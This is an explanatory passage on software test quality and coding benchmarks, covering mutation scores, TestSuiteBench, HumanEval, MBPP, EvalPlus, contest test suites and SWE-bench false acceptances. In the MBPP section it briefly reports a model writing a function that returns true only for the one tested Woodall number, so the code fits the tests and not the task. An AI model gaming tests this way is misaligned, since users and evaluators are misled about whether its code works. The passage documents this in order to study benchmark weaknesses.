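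Concurrency faults depend on timing. Suppose two parts of a program add 50 and 30 to an account that holds 100. If both read the balance before either writes it back, the account ends up with 150 or 130 instead of 180. Most tests don't control the order in which the operating system runs the parts, and one may nearly always finish before the other starts, so the fault goes unnoticed. In the university lecture *Testing (Part 3/3)*, Kellogg counts this order as one of the program's inputs because it can change the result.

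Testing crash recovery requires interrupting the program. An editor that saves a document by overwriting the old file can lose both versions if the power fails halfway. A safer editor writes a new file, then replaces the old one with it. After an ordinary save, the two editors leave identical files, so a test that only opens the saved document cannot distinguish between them.

### Code that works but is insecure

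An attacker looks for inputs that no ordinary user would try, so code can pass a thorough functional suite and still be unsafe. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often this happens with AI coding agents. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities, they removed the surrounding code at three scales, from a single function to a large part of a project, and asked agents to write it again. This produced 450 tasks. The instructions describe what the code must do and never mention security. One hidden suite checks whether the code works, and another attacks the running program.

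The researchers ran both suites on the original vulnerable code and on the repaired version before using them. The functional suite had to accept both versions, while the security suite had to reject the vulnerable one and accept the repaired one. By design, the functional tests can't detect the vulnerability. The security tests are partial too, because a program that does nothing passes all of them.

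The six agents passed the functional suite on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and security suites on only 25.1%. In one task, an agent had to rewrite the part of a Java application that imports archives of YAML files, a text format for structured data. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote 207 lines, tested them with its own 33 checks, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it used a YAML reader that creates objects of any Java class named in the file, which an attacker can exploit by uploading a malicious file. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted reader and passed all the tests.

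These rates don't show how much AI-written code is insecure in general, because every task comes from a place where programmers had already made a security mistake, and the selection favoured difficult cases. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen team supplied the computing power. Its model Qwen3.8-Max helped to write the tests and was also one of the six agents tested, although it ranked in the middle.

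Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* describes a similar result for four other models. Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, initiated and funded the study, but a separate organisation, The Weather Report Inc., controlled the design and conclusions. According to Checkmarx, the models write working code 83% to 95% of the time, and 24% to 36% of that code is secure. A press account, Lagonsin's *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (2026), instead gives 24% to 36% as the share of all answers that were both working and secure. Under either interpretation, most of the working code was insecure.

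The two studies differ on how much a simple reminder helps. Lagonsin reports a gain of 1 to 8 percentage points on tasks in existing projects. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence about security to the instructions, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose by 15.6 to 21.5 points for three of the four agents they retested, and by 1.1 points for the fourth. Even then, no agent passed both suites on as many as half of the tasks.

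In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 32 models from seven families on 119 short tasks. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest ones, but no family closed the gap between its functional and security results.

### Line coverage and mutation score

Testers can't count the faults a suite would miss, so they use other measures of the suite. The most common is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing. It shows whether the faulty code ran, but not whether anything went wrong or whether an assertion would have caught it. For example, a single test with a price of 50 and 120 points gives `amount_due` 100% line coverage, but the faulty function still passes.

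Missing code doesn't lower line coverage either, because the measure counts only lines that exist. If the programmer had forgotten the loyalty discount and written just `return price`, one test would have covered the whole function.

Branch coverage is stricter, since it requires each condition to be true in one test and false in another. Kellogg points out that two tests can achieve this for any number of `if` statements in a row, one making every condition true and the other making every condition false. N such statements create 2ᴺ paths through the program. If each of the 20 options above controls one `if` statement, two of the 1,048,576 combinations are enough for full line and branch coverage.

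Mutation testing also takes the assertions into account. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with a small deliberate fault, and runs the suite on them. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite rejects. To reject a mutant, a test has to run the changed code, and the resulting error has to reach an assertion that catches it.

Suppose the tool makes mutants of `amount_due` by raising or lowering one of its numbers by one, replacing `>=` with another comparison, changing `/` to `*` or changing `-` to `+`. That gives 15 mutants, and four tests reject them all:

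| Price | Points | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99 | 50 |
| 50 | 100 | 40 |
| 50 | 120 | 38 |
| 10 | 120 | 0 |

The expected results are all correct, and `amount_due` passes. The suite has 100% line coverage and a 100% mutation score, but the function still charges one dollar too little when a customer with 127 points makes a 50-dollar purchase.

A mutation score depends on which changes the tool makes. The score here would have been lower if the tool had also replaced `/` with `//`, which in Python divides and rounds down. That mutant is the correct program, and it also passes all four tests. A tester who investigated why both programs passed would have found the fault.

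A mutation score below 100% doesn't always mean the suite is weak. For whole numbers of points, `points > 99` means the same as `points >= 100`, so no test can reject a mutant that swaps one for the other. As Kellogg explains, no algorithm can always determine whether a mutant behaves exactly like the original program. Testers therefore have to inspect the surviving mutants themselves or accept some uncertainty in the score.

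### Documented behaviour that no test checks

Line coverage and mutation score both start from the code as someone wrote it. Paul and Holmes (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, started from what the documentation leads a developer to expect. They examined ten popular open-source Java libraries with a tool that works in three steps:

1. The tool runs the tests and records which of them call each method, Java's name for a function that belongs to a class.
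2. A language model reads the method's documentation and code and lists the behaviours a developer would expect, usually in one sentence each.
3. The model compares this list with the tests that call the method and marks the behaviours they validate. Any that remain are possible gaps.

One library has an `emptyArray` method that, according to its documentation, returns the same empty array object every time. The developers' only test for it checks that the array is empty. That test covers every line of the method, but it would still pass if someone changed the method to create a new array on each call. One more assertion, comparing the objects from two calls, would catch that change.

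The tool listed 20,729 behaviours in 8,922 methods and flagged 5,083 of them (24.5%) as untested. A second language model reviewed all the flags, and the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand. They estimated that 71.3% of the flagged behaviours were real gaps, or about 17.5% of all the behaviours listed.

Paul and Holmes call 17.5% a lower bound, because the tool can overlook a behaviour or wrongly decide that a test validates it. It is still an estimate from a small sample, and the hand check gives it a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The share ranged from 6.6% in a library for reading command-line options to 29.3% in JFreeChart, which draws charts. Common gaps included exceptions that a method should throw, side effects, and the handling of empty or missing inputs, all of which ordinary tests can check. Five gaps led the researchers to inconsistencies in the libraries,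 which the developers fixed after hearing about them.

Line coverage barely predicted where the gaps in testing were. Of the methods with 100% line coverage, 38.2% had at least one untested behaviour. Mutation score was a better predictor, but 29.6% of methods with a perfect score still had at least one untested behaviour. Mutation score explained only about 16% of the variation in how much of a method's expected behaviour the tests validated.

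Paul and Holmes also examined automatically generated suites for four of the libraries. EvoSuite, which searches for tests that reach more of the code, left 20.6% of the expected behaviours untested, and ASTER, which uses a language model, left 27.1%. Neither tool uses the documentation. By the study's figures, the developers' own suites left about 16% untested in these libraries. The comparison is rough because the sets of methods differ and the researchers reused the 71.3% correction without a new manual check. In one library, EvoSuite's suite left less untested than the developers' suite did, 15.8% against 20.2%.

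### TestSuiteBench

EvoSuite and ASTER generate tests for code that already exists. An AI agent building a new program may have only a description from which to work out its tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents do this. It covers 165 open-source command-line applications written in Rust, Go, C or C++. For each one, the agent receives a written specification, typically about 5,600 words long, and must write a complete test suite without seeing the program or its code.

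The applications and their reference tests come from ProgramBench. The researchers first removed tests that needed the internet or too much computing power, or that gave inconsistent results. A coding agent then drafted a specification that described all the behaviour the remaining tests check. The mutants came next:

1. For each section of the specification, the researchers selected up to six reference tests that check something it describes.
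2. For each selected test, an agent changed the program's source code to violate the requirement behind that test, while trying to leave everything else intact.
3. The researchers kept the best three mutants per section and had an agent revise them so that fewer unrelated tests would fail.
4. They discarded any mutant that its target test accepted, and any that more than 20% of the other tests rejected.

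This left 12,130 mutants, about 74 per application. Of these, 73% fail exactly one reference test, up from 32% before the revision. Such a mutant behaves almost exactly like the original program, so a suite has to check one specific behaviour to reject it.

The researchers also improved each specification by having agents write programs and tests from the draft, then correcting wording that caused failures. They repeated this until the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests.

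A generated test counts as valid if it passes on the original program. Only valid tests count towards the mutation score, because a test that fails on every program would otherwise reject every mutant. The reference suite rejects all the mutants, so a score of 100% is possible. The last column below shows how well the same agents did when writing the program from the specification.

| Agent's model | Valid tests | Mutants rejected | Reference tests that the agent's own program passed |
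|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The best suites were almost entirely valid but missed nearly half of the mutants. The models that wrote them had mostly interpreted the specification correctly, since their own programs passed more than 90% of the reference tests. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the original program to experiment with raised its share of valid tests from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Unclear requirements therefore don't explain the low scores.

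The number of tests explains part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. But Claude Opus 5 wrote only about 9% fewer and still missed 44.5% of the mutants. Combining the suites from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the score only to 59%, so these models largely missed the same behaviours. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues) likewise describes language models' test suites as tending to be superficial.

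Several of the missed mutants came from ast-grep, a tool that searches source code for patterns. One mutant ignores the second file when a user asks it to search two. Claude Opus 5 caught it with a two-file test, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tested only one file at a time.

Another mutant misses `await` expressions only when the code is in JavaScript and the user names no file, so that the search covers the current folder. Claude Opus 5 had tested `await` only in Python, and its closest JavaScript test used a different pattern and named a file. GPT-5.6 Sol had not tested `await` at all.

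A third mutant passed the tests because an assertion was too weak. The mutant outputs a command-completion script for the Zsh shell when the user requests one for Elvish, another command-line shell. Claude Opus 5 had written a test that requests the Elvish script, but it checks only that the script is long and mentions some commands, which is also true of the Zsh script.

### What a mutation score misses

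TestSuiteBench discards any mutant that its target tests accept, so the reference suites reject every mutant that remains. A faulty program that passes the whole reference suite therefore can't become a mutant, and an agent gets no credit for a test that would catch it. The reference tests check only inputs and outputs, so the score doesn't cover most faults in speed, concurrency, crash recovery and security. The benchmark also has at most three mutants for each section of a specification, though a section may describe many more behaviours.

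A score of 55.5% also does not mean that a suite would reject 55.5% of real faulty programs. Each mutant violates a single requirement, whereas an unfinished program may lack a whole feature, which almost any test of that feature would reveal. But real faults can also involve rarer conditions than any mutant does. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that their mutants need not resemble real faults in kind or frequency. The score also gives every mutant the same weight, whether it prints the wrong completion script or deletes a user's files. Adversarial methods for strengthening SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing projects, instead look for wrong repairs that the current tests accept.

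Selecting mutants that only one test rejects can also produce artificial faults. Without further instructions, the agent that made the mutants sometimes copied values from the target test. One mutant of hostctl, a program that manages a computer's list of host names, failed only if the user added three domains named `site1.test`, `site2.test` and `site3.test`. It would have passed a good test of the same feature that used other names. When Egashira and colleagues told the agent to change the underlying logic instead, the new mutant kept only the first of three domains, whatever their names.

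A high mutation score can come from a test that is too strict. In 20 of the applications, the specification originally included the exact place in the source code where the program reports an error, such as line 24 of a particular file. That location was different in every mutant, so a single test of the error message could reject all of them without checking the requirements they violated. The test would count as valid because the original program would pass it, but almost any other correct program written from scratch would fail. The researchers found these cases by hand and removed the locations.

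## Benchmarks of single functions and contest problems

TestSuiteBench uses faulty programs to grade test suites, whereas most coding benchmarks use test suites to grade programs. In the simplest of these, each program is a single short function.

OpenAI introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), and later benchmarks of this kind followed its format. The prompt contains the first line of a Python function, with its name and arguments, and a short description of what it should do, often with an example or two. The model writes the rest, and the benchmark runs the function on a short list of inputs with known answers. The paper also found that the text of wrong functions often resembled the reference solution more closely than the text of correct ones did.

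### pass@k

A language model can write a different function each time it receives the same prompt. Benchmarks therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes the tests, averaged over all tasks.

To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 attempts per task and counted the number c that passed. If someone picks k of the n attempts at random, the chance that they all fail is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. So for one task

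pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If two of ten attempts pass, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 49% here and is too low on average.

OpenAI's Codex passed the tests for 28.8% of HumanEval tasks with one attempt per task and 70.2% with 100. This metric, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes its tests, even if the function is wrong, so each extra attempt gives a wrong function another chance to pass.

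Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. On each easy task, a model writes a correct function in 90% of its attempts, and the other attempts fail. On each hard task, it never writes a correct function, but 2% of its attempts pass because the tests are weak. The chance that at least one of k attempts passes on a hard task is 1 − 0.98ᵏ.

| Attempts (k) | Reported pass@k | Tasks with a correct attempt | Share of "solved" tasks with no correct attempt |
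|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 45.0% | 2% |
| 10 | 59.1% | 50.0% | 15% |
| 100 | 93.4% | 50.0% | 46% |

The same suite is nearly accurate at k = 1 and almost useless at k = 100. The example is extreme because the model can never solve the hard tasks. If it sometimes could, more attempts would also make a correct solution more likely, and a false acceptance raises pass@k only when no other attempt at that task is correct.

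### HumanEval and MBPP

HumanEval's 164 hand-written tasks have an average of 7.7 tests each, by OpenAI's count. Liu and colleagues counted 9.6, but their average includes four very simple tasks with about 100 random checks each. Without those four tasks, the average is 7.3.

Google's MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) appeared a month later, with 974 tasks written by crowd workers. Each task has three tests, all of which are included in the prompt. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) describes a task that asks for a function to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. No test string contains the character more than twice, so a function that deletes every occurrence passes, and every solution from the paper's best model did this.

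To see how common this was, they wrote harder tests for 50 tasks. The model had solved 33 of these under the original tests but only 29 under the harder ones, so about 12% of the apparent successes were false. The rate for individual functions is probably higher, because a task still counted as solved if any one of the model's 80 attempts passed the harder tests.

Another MBPP task asks whether a number is a Woodall number, meaning one of the form n·2ⁿ − 1. The three tests use 383, which is a Woodall number, and 254 and 200, which are not. The model wrote a function that returns true for 383 and false for everything else. Austin and colleagues considered such cases rare. Showing the model three tests instead of one helped it solve only three more problems, which suggests that it mostly wasn't writing code to fit the tests.

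MBPP's tests also reject reasonable programs. One description asks for a function "to find sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", and the tests expect it to return the text "Found a match!" or "Not matched!". A programmer who had not seen the tests would be more likely to return true or false, or the matching sequences themselves. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, wrote alternative sets of assertions for such cases and accepted a function that satisfied any one set. They gave the models only the description and allowed 25 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 62.9% of the tasks with the original descriptions and tests, 78.5% with the alternative tests, and 88.2% with both the alternative tests and clarified descriptions. Accepting several formats also gives a wrong function more ways to pass, but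 that is unlikely to explain a gain this large.

### EvalPlus

The best-known attempt to repair HumanEval is EvalPlus, the system that Liu and colleagues built to find inputs such as the one that exposed ChatGPT's common-elements function. It works in five steps:

1. **Seed inputs.** ChatGPT receives a task's reference solution and some of the existing test inputs, and writes about 30 new inputs meant to cover difficult cases.
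2. **Mutation.** A program picks an input at random and makes a small change that suits its type. It might add 1 to a number, repeat or replace an item in a list, or cut a piece out of a string. The new input joins the pool and can itself change later. This yields about 1,000 more inputs per task, and it is much cheaper than asking ChatGPT for them.
3. **Contracts.** For 83 of the 164 tasks, the researchers wrote conditions that an input must meet, such as n > 0. EvalPlus discards inputs that break them, since the task doesn't specify what a correct function should do with those.
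4. **Comparison.** EvalPlus runs the model's function and the reference solution on every remaining input. Any difference counts as a failure.
5. **Reduction.** As an option, an algorithm selects a much smaller suite that is nearly as effective.

The fourth step is reliable only if the reference solutions are correct, and 18 of HumanEval's were defective. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One, meant to check whether a date is valid, contained a condition of the form "the month is April, June, September or November *and* the day is below 1 *or* above 30". Python groups "and" before "or", so the function rejected the 31st of any month, including 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's own tests revealed this. If Liu and colleagues had kept that reference, their new tests would have rejected every correct date-checking function, so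 they rewrote and tested all 164 reference solutions.

The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764.1 tests per task on average. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means that 20 of the 145 functions HumanEval had accepted were wrong. The reduced suites show how much the choice of tests matters. Each one contains the original tests plus a few that the algorithm selected for a particular purpose:

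| Suite | Tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Plus tests that run more branches | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Plus tests that reject more mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Plus tests that reject other models' wrong functions | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Plus all of these | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

About four well-chosen extra tests per task caught most of the errors that 750 did. Tests chosen for branch coverage caught few of these errors. The most useful basis for choosing tests was a collection of other models' mistakes, which is available only after someone has run a larger suite on those models.

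Liu and colleagues also report that the stronger tests changed the ranking of models. On HumanEval, ChatGPT and the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama each solved 120 tasks, and Phind-CodeLlama, another open model, solved 117. On HumanEval+, ChatGPT solved 104, WizardCoder 106 and Phind 110. These figures come from a single answer per task, and the margins are small. When pass@1 was averaged over many random attempts, Phind was ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests, and WizardCoder was about eight percentage points behind ChatGPT on both suites. The evidence that weak tests distort scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they reverse rankings.

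More attempts can widen or narrow the gap between scores on the original and enlarged suites, depending on the model. For CodeGen-2B, a small open model, the gap grew from 3.3 points at pass@1 to 11.0 at pass@100. For ChatGPT, it shrank from 6.9 points to 2.9, because with 100 attempts the model had usually written a correct function as well.

That second result is less reassuring in practice, because someone who generates functions until one passes will use that one, even if a later attempt would have been correct. Suppose a model's attempts at a task are correct 20% of the time and wrong but accepted 10% of the time. The first function to pass is then correct with probability 20/30, or two thirds, however many attempts the user allows. A model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt is still more reliable.

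Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used HumanEval's tests to select functions and HumanEval+ to identify false acceptances, the selected functions that were wrong. Weaker models had a larger share of false acceptances, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Across the whole benchmark, this share also rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so later acceptances came mostly from hard tasks, where a function that passes is more likely to be wrong. If an accepted wrong function does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy for all four models in their main comparison is to stop after at most five attempts.

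### Programming contests

Contest problems are harder than HumanEval's, and their official tests are stricter. A contestant submits a complete program that reads an input and prints an answer, and a server called a judge runs it on hidden tests with limits on time and memory. But Codeforces and LeetCode, two of the largest contest sites, don't publish their full sets of hidden tests (*VeriContest*, 2026), so researchers who turn contest problems into benchmarks have to make their own tests.

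DeepMind's researchers did this for AlphaCode, an early system for contest problems. They collected problems from Codeforces and elsewhere into a dataset called CodeContests, and made new tests by changing numbers and characters in existing inputs. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output for it. In the parts used for evaluation, they also dropped problems that had fewer than five such tests, and problems whose tests all had the same output, such as "YES", because a program could pass those by always printing that output.

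*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports a manual check of its results. For each dataset, including an older collection of contest problems called APPS, the researchers took 50 problems that a small version of their model had apparently solved and read one accepted solution to each.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
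| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, before | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The 4% is two solutions out of 50, so the true rate could be above 10%. HumanEval's 30% is about twice the share of wrong functions among the GPT-4 functions that passed its tests. This is unsurprising, because the 30% comes from a much weaker model that had up to 200 attempts at each task. On CodeContests, the model had up to a million attempts at each task.

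The new tests were much less effective at catching slow programs. Codeforces shows only the beginning of any test longer than about 400 characters, so the large inputs that would make a slow program exceed its time limit were missing. Small changes to short inputs don't produce long ones.

The new tests also caused false rejections. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that in 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests reject some solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Some of these problems have several right answers, but the tests accept only one. In others, a changed input breaks the rules of the problem, for instance by including a zero where the problem specifies a positive number.

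Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *CodeContests+* that only 67.1% of CodeContests' 1.18 million generated tests were valid. They then ran 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems and compared the results with the recorded verdicts. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. Such a suite also rejects nearly all wrong submissions, so it would look excellent to anyone who measured only false acceptances.

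Their replacement uses two AI agents. One writes a program that generates inputs, including some too large for a language model to write out itself, such as a graph with a million points. The other writes a program that checks each input against the rules of the problem and reports violations so that the first agent can fix its generator. A known correct solution supplies the expected outputs, and where several answers are right, a separate program checks them. The new suites used about 25 tests per problem instead of 101, and were reliable in both directions on over 80% more problems.

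Others choose inputs with particular faults in mind. *AutoCode* (2025) uses every possible small input, extreme values, and inputs designed to make inefficient programs run out of time. For *AetherCode* (2025), 67 contest experts wrote tests to make wrong solutions that the researchers had collected fail. A suite that rejects all the collected solutions may still be weak if there are few of them, so a team of experienced problem-setters also reviewed the tests for every problem.

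Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, automated the search for such tests. Their agent reads a submission that an existing suite accepted but the official judge rejected, experiments with it, and looks for a valid input on which it fails. They compared several suites with official verdicts on 2,000 problems. The figures below are for the 1,000 problems that need no special checking program:

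| Suite | Wrong submissions accepted | Correct submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| HardTests | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| TACO | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| CodeContests++ (with the agent's tests) | 3.7% | 4.1% |

CodeContests rejects few correct submissions here because Shi and colleagues first removed invalid inputs from every suite. The last row favours their own suite, since the agent wrote its tests to defeat wrong submissions that CodeContests+ had accepted. Shi and colleagues think the rejected "correct" submissions have faults that the official judge missed. Experts found no invalid inputs in a sample of 600 of the agent's tests, which supports this view, but the comparison can't show whether they are right because it treats the official verdict as the truth.

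Finding these inputs is difficult even for an agent that can read the code and is told that it is wrong. The most successful model, DeepSeek V3.2, found one for 64.8% of the submissions it was tested on, but for only 23.8% with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

### Saturation

The agent's work is better judged by its effect on programs it did not target. When Shi and colleagues regraded the answers of recent models with the stronger tests, scores fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points, far less than GPT-4's 12 points on HumanEval+. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 83.3% to 81.6%, and the weakest model, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, from 51.0% to 47.5%. The only change in ranking was that GPT-5 Mini went from 0.2 points behind Gemini 3.0 Flash to 0.2 points ahead. Shi and colleagues call GPT-5 Mini "more robust" on this basis, but a difference that small could easily be chance. *OJBench* (2025)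 also shows every model's score falling as the number of tests grows.

The leading models have little room left to differ on short functions. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026) tested 15 models on a HumanEval-style benchmark for programming quantum computers. On its 151 standard tasks, the best score was 98.7%, and the models together solved all but one task. On a harder version, the best score was 63.8%, and together they left 31 tasks unsolved. Allowing five attempts instead of one did not separate the leaders, which gained at most about six points. GPT-6 Astra gained nothing on three of four suites, while models specialised in quantum programming gained up to 38 points.

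Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their results are too close to tell apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found signs of this in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). Their index, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out, compares the best score s₁ with the fifth-best s₅ on a benchmark of n tasks:

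R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / nᵅ], and the index is exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means the gap between the top scores is small compared with the uncertainty in them. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, which treats a benchmark of 164 tasks as if it had only about 13. If the top scores on such a benchmark range from 95% to 98%, the index is 0.84, which they class as high saturation. With α = 1, the usual choice if tasks are independent, it would be 0.11, which is low. The number of benchmarks classed as saturated therefore depends a good deal on α.

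Adding tests does little to separate models whose programs are already correct. It lowers a model's score only on tasks where wrong code had been passing, so it separates the leading models only if some of them pass with wrong code more often than others. Harder tasks separate them better, as the quantum benchmark shows, but they take time to write and check, and models improve quickly.

Mistakes in the benchmark also matter more when scores are close to 100%. A model that scores 98.7% on 151 tasks has failed two. HumanEval had 18 defective reference solutions in 164 tasks, and far fewer would be enough to decide which of two such models ranks higher.

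## Benchmarks of repairs to existing projects

A programmer who repairs an existing project has to fix the reported fault without breaking anything else, so a benchmark of repairs has to test for both. The best known is SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django and the mathematics library SymPy. Each task pairs an issue, which is a fault report or request on the code-sharing site GitHub, with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review before merging. SWE-bench treats the merged change, called the gold patch, as the correct answer. The AI system receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch.

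The pull request also added or changed some tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark grades a patch with two sets of tests, both hidden from the AI system:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. They check that the patch resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the gold patch. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

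A patch counts as solving the task only if it passes all of the task's tests. Researchers call such a patch "plausible", whether or not it is correct. The term comes from older work on automatic program repair.

Sorting the tests into these sets requires running them on only two programs, the old code and the code with the gold patch. This shows that the suite accepts one correct program and rejects one wrong one, the unrepaired code, but not how it treats a half-finished repair. TestSuiteBench, by comparison, runs each suite on about 74 faulty versions of a program.

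The developers who wrote SWE-bench's tests had little reason to make them more thorough. They could read the patch itself, so the tests only had to confirm that it worked and fail if somebody later undid it. A benchmark's tests have to separate correct patches from incorrect ones that the developers never saw. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness of SWE-bench's tests to this difference in purpose.

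### A password that isn't text

One of their examples is a Django task about the command that opens the client program of PostgreSQL, a database. The issue asks Django to start the client with Python's `subprocess.run` function and to pass the password in an environment variable named `PGPASSWORD`. The function accepts only text as the value of such a variable, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. The wrong patches skip the conversion:

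```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # gold patch
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # wrong patches
```

The original test uses the password `'secret'`, which is already text, so converting it changes nothing and the two lines do the same thing. If the password in Django's settings is the number 123456, the gold patch converts it to text, while the other line causes an error. Yu, Cao and colleagues added a test with a numeric password, and 25 AI-written patches that had passed the original tests failed it. The original test ran the faulty line in all 25, but with a text password, which the line handles correctly.

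They count all 25 as wrong. That is a reasonable reading, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a maintainer might reply that users should put passwords in quotation marks.

Another Django task is less ambiguous. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button, which saves a copy of a record. The button used to depend on the user's permission to change records, and the task was to make it depend on permission to add them instead. One agent's patch required both permissions. The original tests had no user who could add records but not change them, so the patch passed.

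### Running the developers' other tests

Most studies of these tests use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen out tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Each of 1,699 tasks had three reviewers, and OpenAI kept 500 tasks.

Even Verified runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, though a project may have hundreds of others. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the developers' tests on the 877 plausible patches that three AI systems had written for Verified. They ignored tests of coding style and repeated each suspicious test 20 times on the gold patch to exclude tests that sometimes fail by chance.

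On average, 7.8% of the plausible patches failed a test that the gold patch passed. Excluding these patches lowered the three systems' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One of the patches was meant to make Django write session data in an older format. It passed the benchmark's tests but failed a test in another file, because Django's existing code for reading that format couldn't read the result.

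These false acceptances are the hardest in this section to dispute, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests and the gold patches pass them. They are also easy to avoid, since the tests already exist.

### Comparing a patch with the gold patch

Wang and colleagues then looked for wrong patches that the developers' tests would miss. Their tool, PatchDiff, searches for a test on which a plausible patch and the gold patch give different results:

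1. It runs the developers' tests and records which functions they call on the way to the patched code.
2. It picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that contain or lead to the patched code.
3. For each of these functions, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
4. It runs each promising test 20 times with each patch and discards any with unstable results.

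PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the plausible patches. In one SymPy task, users got an error about imaginary coordinates when they created an ordinary point with automatic simplification switched off. The gold patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers. An AI system's patch skips the check whenever simplification is off, which removes the false error but also lets SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test creates such a point and fails if SymPy raises no error.

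An issue often allows more than one behaviour, so a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers therefore examined 77 of the 260 patches that differed. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In one undecided case, the issue described an error when saving a chart to a file. Both patches prevent the error, but after the chart is loaded again, its drawing area is available only with the gold patch. The issue doesn't specify whether it should be.

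The researchers estimate that 11.0% of all plausible patches are wrong, based on the 22 wrong patches and others that only the developers' tests had exposed. The estimate counts the 51 undecided patches as correct. If all 51 were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%, so the estimate depends more on how one interprets vague issues than on the sample size.

The difference came from a missing change in only four of the 77 cases, and from an extra change that the gold patch doesn't make in 21. Extra changes account for 8 of the 22 wrong patches. Someone writing tests for the gold patch has no particular reason to cover code that the patch doesn't change.

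### Adding tests to the benchmark

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for the benchmark. When the gold patch and a plausible patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were too weak. They found 26 tasks in Verified whose original tests were too weak, all of which had passed the review by OpenAI's developers. AI systems had submitted 584 plausible patches for these tasks, and the new tests showed that 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong.

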